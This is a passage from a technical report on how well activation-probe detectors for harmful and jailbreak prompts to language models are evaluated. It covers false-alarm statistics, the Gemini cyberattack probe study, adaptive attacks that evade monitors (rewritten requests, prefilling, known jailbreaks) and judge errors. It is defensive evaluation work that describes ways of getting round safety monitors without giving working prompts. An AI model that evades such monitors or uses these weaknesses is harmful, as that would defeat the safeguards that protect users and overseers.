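The evaluator needs enough benign exchanges to set the threshold and a separate set large enough to check it. In the adaptive tests, Zhang's team used 200 prompts to set thresholds at a 5% false positive rate, which leaves ten prompts above the threshold. With a sample this small, the true false positive rate will usually fall between about 2.5% and 8%.

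The ten false-alarm rates the team then measured ranged from 3% to 9%, with HiddenDetect highest. The 9% is slightly outside the expected range, but the test set of 500 benign prompts adds sampling error, and one such result in ten is not surprising. Some thresholds may also not have been calibrated. The paper describes them as calibrated, but its appendix gives fixed values for some of the older detectors, such as 0.5 for HSF.

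Two hundred benign prompts are far too few to set a threshold for a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Even if the evaluator sets the threshold at the highest of the 200 scores, on average about one in 201 new benign prompts, or 0.5%, will score above it. With 10,000 prompts, the evaluator can set the threshold so that ten score above it, and the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 0.05% and 0.17%. With 100,000 prompts, that range narrows to about 0.08% to 0.12%.

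To verify a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs 2,995 separate benign exchanges with no flags, by the same calculation as for a failed search. A good detector could easily fail this test. One with a true rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of passing.

In a larger test of 19,500 benign exchanges, the evaluator can accept up to 12 false alarms and still conclude with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%. A detector with a true rate of 0.05% would pass this test about 80% of the time. Roughly 20,000 exchanges is therefore a sensible minimum for claiming a rate below 0.1%. Each important group of hard negatives needs its own sample.

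These calculations assume that exchanges are independent, so 20,000 messages from 50 people provide much less evidence than 20,000 from different people. They also assume correct labels. If one in 10,000 supposedly benign exchanges is really harmful and the detector catches it, the measured false positive rate rises by 0.01 percentage points. That hardly matters for a target of 0.1%, but it is as large as the entire rate allowed by a target of 0.01%. People should therefore check every flagged exchange in the benign set, which is feasible because there are few of them.

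### The Gemini probe evaluation

The most detailed published example of these measurements is the January 2026 evaluation by Kramár and colleagues. Their detectors flag requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are hard to avoid in this area because attackers and defenders ask similar questions.

The team used four benign test sets and five harmful ones. The largest benign set contained 33,132 short coding prompts. Another had 812 coding prompts padded with whole software repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The other two contained hard negatives. One had short security questions selected by experts, such as how attackers had exploited a known flaw in a past breach, and the other had synthetic conversations that discuss security without becoming malicious.

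The harmful sets contained short attack requests, the same kind of request hidden in very long prompts, conversations that gradually became malicious, known jailbreaks applied to the short requests, and requests that another model had rewritten.

The team deliberately tested the probes on data that differed from the data used to build them. Ordinary traffic for training came from one Google product, and ordinary traffic for validation and testing came from another. The team chose thresholds using non-coding prompts and short attacks, then tested on coding prompts. Most of the probes never trained on long prompts, because long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. The team also removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts because they were built from requests in the training data.

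To choose each threshold, the team minimised a weighted average of the error rates on the validation data:

E = Σ wᵢeᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here eᵢ is the error rate on set i. The weight wᵢ is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The team chose these weights because real attacks are rare and it considers occasional false alarms on security questions acceptable.

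The table shows results for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a separate classifier. An attention probe learns which tokens to give more weight. The "maximum" version uses the highest-scoring tokens instead of a weighted average. The probe the team selected for further experiments takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

| Test set | Linear average | Attention | Attention, maximum | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
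|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long coding prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 44% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Security questions flagged | 11% | 10% | 17% | 7% | 14% |
| Security conversations flagged | 8% | 3% | 70% | 11% | 20% |
| Short attacks missed | 14% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 9% |
| Long attacks missed | 99% | 88% | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| Attack conversations missed | 63% | 36% | 3% | 26% | 14% |
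| Known jailbreaks missed | 70% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Rewritten attacks missed | 48% | 43% | 4% | 42% | 21% |

The attention probe had no false alarms on long prompts, but it missed 88% of the attacks in them. The maximum version caught all of those attacks and had the best recall on every other harmful set, but it flagged 44% of harmless long prompts and 70% of harmless security conversations. A developer who compared only the results on harmful sets would choose the maximum version, even though its false alarms make it the least usable detector in the table.

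The selected probe handled long prompts well without having trained on any. It missed 3% of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Since the benign set had only 812 long prompts, the true false positive rate could be between about 0.6% and 2.3%. The rates for hard negatives are even less certain. The paper doesn't say how many there were, but most of the percentages fit totals of 149 questions and 61 conversations. If those totals are right, the selected probe's 11% on conversations is seven false alarms, and the true rate could be between about 5% and 22%.

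The weighted average hides some of these differences. The attention probe missed nearly all the long attacks, yet its overall error was 3.5%, only moderately worse than the selected probe's 2.6%. The overall figures are also hard to reproduce. Applying the published weights to all nine of the selected probe's rates gives about 4.2% rather than 2.6%, so the team may have left out some sets or divided them differently. The separate rates are a better basis for choosing a detector because another company may weight them differently.

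The rewritten attacks came from what the team calls adaptive red teaming, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each harmful request once. An automated judge compared the answer to the rewritten request with the answer a version of Gemini without safety training gave to the original. An attack counted as successful only if the monitor didn't flag it and the answer was at least as harmful as that baseline. This guards against counting requests that rewriting had made harmless.

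An earlier version gave the attacking model up to ten attempts and told it after each one whether it had passed the monitor and obtained a harmful answer. In tests on 100 requests, with 20 runs each, this did no better than repeating the first attempt independently. By the reasoning used for weak attacks, that is a warning sign about the search, since an attacker can always ignore feedback. The team therefore kept the simpler version, then ran an automated search for better instructions for the attacking model, which raised the single-attempt success rate from 20% to 26%.

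The test used the same 431 rewritten requests for every detector, so it was not adapted to each one separately. Even so, the selected probe missed 42% of the rewritten requests, compared with 2% of the known jailbreaks. An attack designed against that probe could evade it even more often.

Kramár et al. state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, and they cite Nasr et al. for the view that reducing it is extremely difficult and perhaps impossible.

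## Common shortcomings in published probe evaluations

Readers of published probe evaluations often have to work out a detector's limits themselves, because the developers left out a test, ran one too small to be conclusive, or scored it in a way that favoured the detector.

### Missing adaptive tests

Zhang and colleagues compare MTK with 19 earlier detectors in a table. Nine of these rely on the model's internal features, and all nine have an open circle, meaning "no support", in the column for adaptive attacks. MTK has a filled circle. An open circle could mean either that a detector failed an adaptive test or that nobody ran one.

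Three of the nine, HiddenDetect, SaP and HSF, failed when Zhang's group attacked them. For five others (LoD, ToxicDetector, NC-MLP, EEG-Defender and JailDAM), the group reports no adaptive test of its own and gives no reason for the open circle, so the circle doesn't show that they failed.

*JBShield* (2025) includes adaptive tests of its detector, which looks for two signals in a prompt's activations, one associated with harmful content and one with jailbreaks. The paper reports three adaptive attacks on each of five open models, with 50 prompts per test. In ten of the 15 tests, it reports no successful attacks, and the highest success rate in the other five was 18%.

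*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026), which also proposes a rival detector, later measured an average attack success rate of 46.2% on Llama-3-8B, where JBShield's developers had reported 0%. Both figures can be correct. Zero successes in 50 attempts gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 5.8% on the success rate of the attack the developers used, but no bound on the success rate of a better attack.

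The original paper, *JBShield*, reports its test inconsistently. The text gives one attack's average success rate as 0.4%, but the five figures in the table average 3.6%. The paper also leaves unclear which part of the system was attacked. JBShield has a detector and a second component that alters the model's activations after the detector flags an input. The text describes attacks on the second component, but the table's caption mentions only the detector.

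An ordinary version of one attack had succeeded against the second component 36% of the time on Mistral-7B and 18% on Vicuna-7B, while the adaptive version succeeded 14% and 0% of the time. If both tests covered the same component, the attacker did worse knowing the defense, which is a warning sign of a weak search. If they covered different components, the figures aren't comparable.

Zhang's group also seems to have applied different standards to different detectors. In its table, GradCuff, SmoothLLM and JailGuard, which rely on other signals, have filled circles for adaptive attacks, although they were not among the four detectors that the group attacked. The group presumably credited them for evaluations in their original papers, but it gave JBShield no credit for the one in its own. The table lists adaptive attacks as not applicable to Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, even though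 red-teamers had spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype.

Both groups that broke earlier detectors were promoting one of their own, which gave them a reason to search hard for weaknesses in the others. Their successful attacks are still good evidence because anyone can rerun them. A team's failure to break its own detector, as with JBShield and MTK, is weaker evidence. Comparison tables would be more useful if they replaced the circles with the measured success rate, the attack used and who ran it, and marked untested cases "not tested".

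### False positive rates that readers have to calculate

*JBShield* reports "accuracy" and F1, a single number that combines precision and recall, for each attack, but its main results don't list a false positive rate.

The "accuracy" must actually be recall. The developers say they tested equal numbers of benign and jailbreak prompts, so a detector that never flags anything would be right half the time. Yet several rival detectors have an accuracy of 0.00 in the results. With equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, recall R and false positive rate F are related to F1 by

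F1 = 2R / (1 + R + F), so F = 2R / F1 − 1 − R

JBShield's published recall figures come from very different operating points. For one attack on Mistral-7B, its recall was 0.82 and its F1 was 0.80, so its false positive rate was about 2 × 0.82 / 0.80 − 1.82 = 0.23. A detector that flags 23% of benign prompts would be unusable as a blocker. For another attack on Vicuna-13B, recall and F1 were both 0.99, so the false positive rate was about 0.01.

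JBShield calibrates its detector separately for each kind of attack, using 30 examples of that kind. In deployment, developers can't know which kind of attack will come next. When the detector was calibrated on one kind and tested on another, recall or accuracy usually stayed above 0.84, but for one attack F1 fell below 0.2. Developers could make the evaluation more realistic by setting one threshold for all attacks, at a stated false positive rate, and by leaving each kind of attack out of calibration in turn.

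### Probes that learn the wording

A probe may rely on a shortcut even when its recall has been measured carefully. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined whether probes recognise harm or only the wording that usually accompanies it. They trained each probe on the last-token activations of prompts from one harmful and one benign public dataset, with at most 500 prompts from each.

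Accuracy was above 98% on new prompts from the same two datasets. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, together with one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on harmful requests from other sources. Recall ranged from 0% to 43% across seven models.

A badly placed threshold could explain only part of this drop. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, but only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench.

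To find the cause, Wang's group first compared the probes with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of datasets. If counting words is almost enough to pass a test, a high score on it can't show that a probe has learned anything more.

The comparison doesn't prove that the probes rely on words, because two methods can produce the same results in different ways. It also used only prompts from the training datasets, where shortcuts work best. In Gao's test on high-stakes conversations, the activation-based monitor caught more cases than the word-based one, though at a slightly higher false positive rate.

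The next experiment used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous words in each harmful prompt while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The rewritten prompts were harmless, but the probes classified only 8% to 37% of them as benign.

When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly. The results for one probe on Llama-3.1-8B, with harmful prompts from AdvBench, show what the two steps separate:

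| Content | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Nearly all flagged | Not reported |
| Harmless | 79% flagged | 4% flagged |

This probe responded much more to phrasing than to content. Changing only the phrasing lowers the share of flagged prompts by 75 percentage points (bottom row), while changing only the content lowers it by about 20 points (left column).

The evaluation omits harmful requests in new phrasing, which an attacker would use. If the probe flagged few of these requests, attackers could evade it just by rewording. Latent Guard's poor recall on reworded prompts suggests that this is a real danger.

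Some of the cleaned prompts may make little sense, because GPT-4o's instructions were to use replacement words that sound similar, with "lauder clothes" as the example for "launder money". A false alarm on nonsense matters less than one on a question that a customer might ask.

In the last experiment, the probes flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues attribute this to trigger words, but many of these questions may also share their phrasing with harmful ones. A cleaner test would change only the alarming word in each question and compare the scores before and after.

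The researchers conclude that the problem is inherent to probing, because it persisted when they changed the layer or the type of classifier. However, they always trained on a single pair of datasets, so they can't rule out that broader training data would help. Their limited training data also makes their probes unrepresentative of production systems. Cunningham and Peng's team, for example, used far more data for its bioweapons probe.

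The models did much better than the probes when the researchers asked them whether a prompt was harmful, answering correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time. This suggests that the information was available and the probes failed to extract it. But the published figures cover the original prompts, not the cleaned ones, so the models may have benefited from the same shortcuts as the probes.

Any developer can repeat these checks with little effort. The most useful test set would contain all four combinations of content and phrasing, with labels checked by people and a word-count classifier as a baseline. Developers should also hold out whole datasets for testing, because a random split leaves the same phrasing in both the training and test data.

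### Adaptive tests that can't settle the question

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) presents a probe designed for attacks in which the user prefills the answer. The probe reads the first few tokens of the model's answer, five in the main tests. According to the abstract, none of 40 such attacks succeeded on any of seven open models.

According to a note on the paper's second version, errors in the evaluation code mean that its experiments don't support its empirical findings, although a theoretical argument about other detectors doesn't depend on those experiments. The figures below are therefore not reliable evidence of how well the probe works, but they show how a table of adaptive tests can look much stronger than it is. Mitra had disclosed most of the limitations before the errors were discovered.

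Each entry gives the share of attacks that the probe flagged, followed by the share that succeeded with the probe running.

| Attack | Prompts | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20 | 0% / 80% | 80% / 20% |
| Adaptive A | 75 | 0% / 33% | 100% / 0% |
| Adaptive B | 50 | 4% / 26% | 100% / 0% |
| Adaptive C | 20 | 0% / 40% | 65% / 30% |
| Adaptive D | 40 | 0% / 53% | 100% / 0% |

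Three of the four adaptive attacks on Llama had a success rate of 0%. But for attack D, the probe also flagged every benign prompt of the same form, so it wasn't distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. For attacks A and B, Mitra didn't measure how often they succeed on Llama without the probe, so they may fail even without it.

Attack C succeeded on 6 of 20 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 12% to 54%, which is too wide to tell a fairly good detector from a poor one. Measuring a rate near 30% to within five percentage points takes about 320 prompts.

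On Mistral, the probe almost never fired, so the attacks succeeded about as often as they would have with no defense. These tests show that the probe failed, but not how an attacker would evade a working probe.

The table also conflicts with the paper's main results. Standard attacks on Llama succeeded on 4 of 20 prompts in the table but on none of 40 in the abstract. If the two tests were equivalent, all four successes would fall in the 20-prompt test only about 1% of the time. For Mistral, the probe flagged none of the 20 standard attacks in the table but 82% of the 40 in the main results.

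The Mistral discrepancy may come from different trained probes. Mitra reports that the released Mistral probe flagged 12% of attacks when rerun with newer software libraries, while a retrained one flagged 80%. Evaluators should therefore record which probe and software versions produced each result.

A more informative table would give four numbers for every attack: the number of prompts, the success rate without the detector, the joint success rate with it, and the false positive rate on benign prompts of the same form. Readers could then see from the first two whether the attack posed any threat, and from the last whether the detector flags everything.

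### Judges that share the detector's mistakes

All these success rates also depend on a judge. The simplest judges apply a rule, such as checking whether an answer contains certain words or begins with a refusal. These rules take little compute and give repeatable results, but they can count an answer as a success when it begins cooperatively and contains nothing useful. A model used as a judge can assess the content, but it also makes mistakes.

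Mitra used both a keyword rule and a model judge. On 200 prefilling attacks against one version of the defense on Mistral, the keyword rule counted 30 (15%) as successful and the model judge counted 41 (20.5%). In a smaller test, three answers that the keyword rule had counted as harmful turned out to be gibberish. The rule therefore missed some harmful answers and counted some harmless ones, and these errors wouldn't necessarily cancel out.

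In another test, the judge saw only the first five tokens of each answer, the same five tokens the probe read. In a prefilling attack, those tokens often just continue the cooperative opening the attacker wrote. A judge that treats this continuation as evidence of harm will agree with a probe that has learned to recognise such openings, even if the rest of the answer is harmless.

Mitra noticed this and repeated the test with a judge that read 30 tokens. With the probes reading the same layers as before, the detection rate fell for five of the six comparable models (four, according to the text). For Qwen-2.5-7B it dropped from 62.5% to 14.3%. On a seventh model, the longer check found no harmful answers in 50 test cases, so recall could not be measured. These figures are among the unsupported ones, but the design is flawed even if they are wrong. A judge should read the whole answer the user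 would receive and should not rely on the same evidence as the detector.

If people check a sample of a judge's verdicts, an evaluator can correct for its errors. Let a be the share of truly harmful answers that the judge calls harmful, b the share of harmless answers that it wrongly calls harmful, and q the success rate it reports. The true success rate p satisfies

q = pa + (1 − p)b, so p = (q − b) / (a − b)

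Suppose a judge labels 90% of successful attacks as harmful, but also 4% of failed ones. A measured success rate of 6% then implies a true rate of about 2.3%, while a measured rate of 60% implies a true rate of about 65%. False verdicts of "harmful" therefore distort the results most when successful attacks are rare, which is when a developer wants to claim that a detector is strong.

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on the sample as in the test, which may not hold under an adaptive search. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool automated judges too, and a search that keeps whichever answer the judge rates as most harmful will tend to select answers whose harmfulness the judge overrates. The people checking the judge should therefore read answers produced by the final attack, including some that the judge rated harmless.

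### Choosing settings on the test data

A developer who tries several versions of a detector and reports the best result will usually overstate its performance, because the best result probably reflects some luck. Suppose ten versions all have a true recall of 90%, and their sampling errors are independent. The highest measured recall among the ten will average about 93% when they are tested on 200 attacks, and about 90.6% on 7,000.

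Cunningham and Wei's team made this mistake by choosing the weights for its probe and second classifier on the same 7,000 or so exchanges that it used for scoring. This probably exaggerated the results only slightly, because the sample was large, the team was adjusting little more than the balance between two scores, and equal weights did almost as well.

The selection problem does not affect the later human red-teaming campaign, because its participants made new attempts. However, they made only one discovery, which is far too few to show whether the chosen weights are better than others. The selection problem therefore weakens the detailed ranking of combinations much more than the claim that the complete system is hard to break.

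JBShield also chose the size of its calibration set using detection results for the same kinds of attack that it later reported. It tried five sizes on Mistral-7B and settled on 30 examples. Trying only five sizes limits the risk, which falls mainly on the Mistral results because the other four models played no part in the choice.

The effect can be much larger when the options differ widely. Mitra first chose each probe's layer by its performance on the training distribution, and chose layer 1 for Mistral. On harmful answers with unfamiliar openings, the layer 1 probe caught 63.6%, while a layer 11 probe caught 90.9%. Even if the code had been sound, 90.9% would not be a fair estimate for layer 11 once the same examples had been used to choose it. A fair estimate would need a further set of openings.

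The remedy is to choose layers, weights and thresholds on validation data and use the test data only once. A developer who has already reused the test data can still report how much the result changes with a simple default, such as equal weights.

### What developers disclose about deployed probes

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both published detailed studies of probes related to those they deploy, but the studies report different kinds of results. Cunningham and colleagues report how Anthropic's system performed on real traffic and in human red-teaming, but they give no false positive rate for benign scientific requests.

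Kramár and colleagues do give false positive rates for hard negatives, but they didn't design a separate attack for each probe. The two studies are even harder to compare because one covers cyberattacks and the other covers mostly chemical and biological weapons.

Published probe evaluations also become outdated quickly, because a probe depends on the activations of a particular model and developers have to retrain and retest it for each new model they release. The natural place for the new results is the system card, where developers report a new model's capabilities and safety test results. A useful entry would cover whether the model has an internal-state detector, what happens after a flag, and how the complete system performed on adaptive attacks and hard negatives.

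### Release and independent testing

Outsiders can check a published evaluation only if they have the materials behind it. The evaluation code lets them look for programming errors, the trained probe lets them attack the same detector the developer tested, and the attack logs let them recalculate the scores.

Mitra released the code, the attacks, the result for every prompt and the judge's instructions, so others can examine the errors. Rerunning the released probes also showed how much one result depended on the software version. Zhang and colleagues have also released code, as have Wang and colleagues. Attack logs could settle the open questions about MTK's joint success rate and the number of attacks used to calculate each recall figure.

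The main objection to releasing test logs and probes is that attackers could misuse them. Logs from a successful test contain working jailbreaks, and attackers can practise on a published probe. Zhang's group considered restricting its work but decided against it, partly because it had used public datasets, existing attack methods and models that anyone can download. The group also argues that withholding the adaptive tests would have hidden how weak existing detectors are.

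This argument is good for undeployed research prototypes but much weaker for deployed detectors. A hosted model's probe is of limited use without access to the model's activations, but anyone with an account could use a log of successful attacks. Deleting the harmful answers from the log wouldn't help much, because the prompts would still work.

Developers can avoid most of this danger by publishing the results without the text of the attempts. A public log could number each attempt and list the question's category, the attacker's access, the detector's score, whether the detector flagged the attempt, and the judge's verdict. Readers could use it to recalculate joint success and uncertainty. Exact scores could still help someone who recognises their own attempts, so the developer of a deployed detector may prefer to publish only whether it flagged each attempt.

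Testers need the full material to check the judge or design a new attack, and the developer can give selected testers controlled access to it. AISI's work on Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers shows that outside testers can find serious weaknesses when a company exempts their accounts from bans. To test a probe, they would also need its scores and, ideally, its weights and the model's activations, on computers that the developer controls. The developer could fix any weaknesses before the testers publish the details.

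A developer that controls who gets access may be tempted to choose sympathetic testers or block an embarrassing report. An agreement made before testing can reduce this risk. It should let the testers publish the success rate, their budget and their level of access whatever the outcome, and let the developer delay only the details that would help someone repeat the attack.
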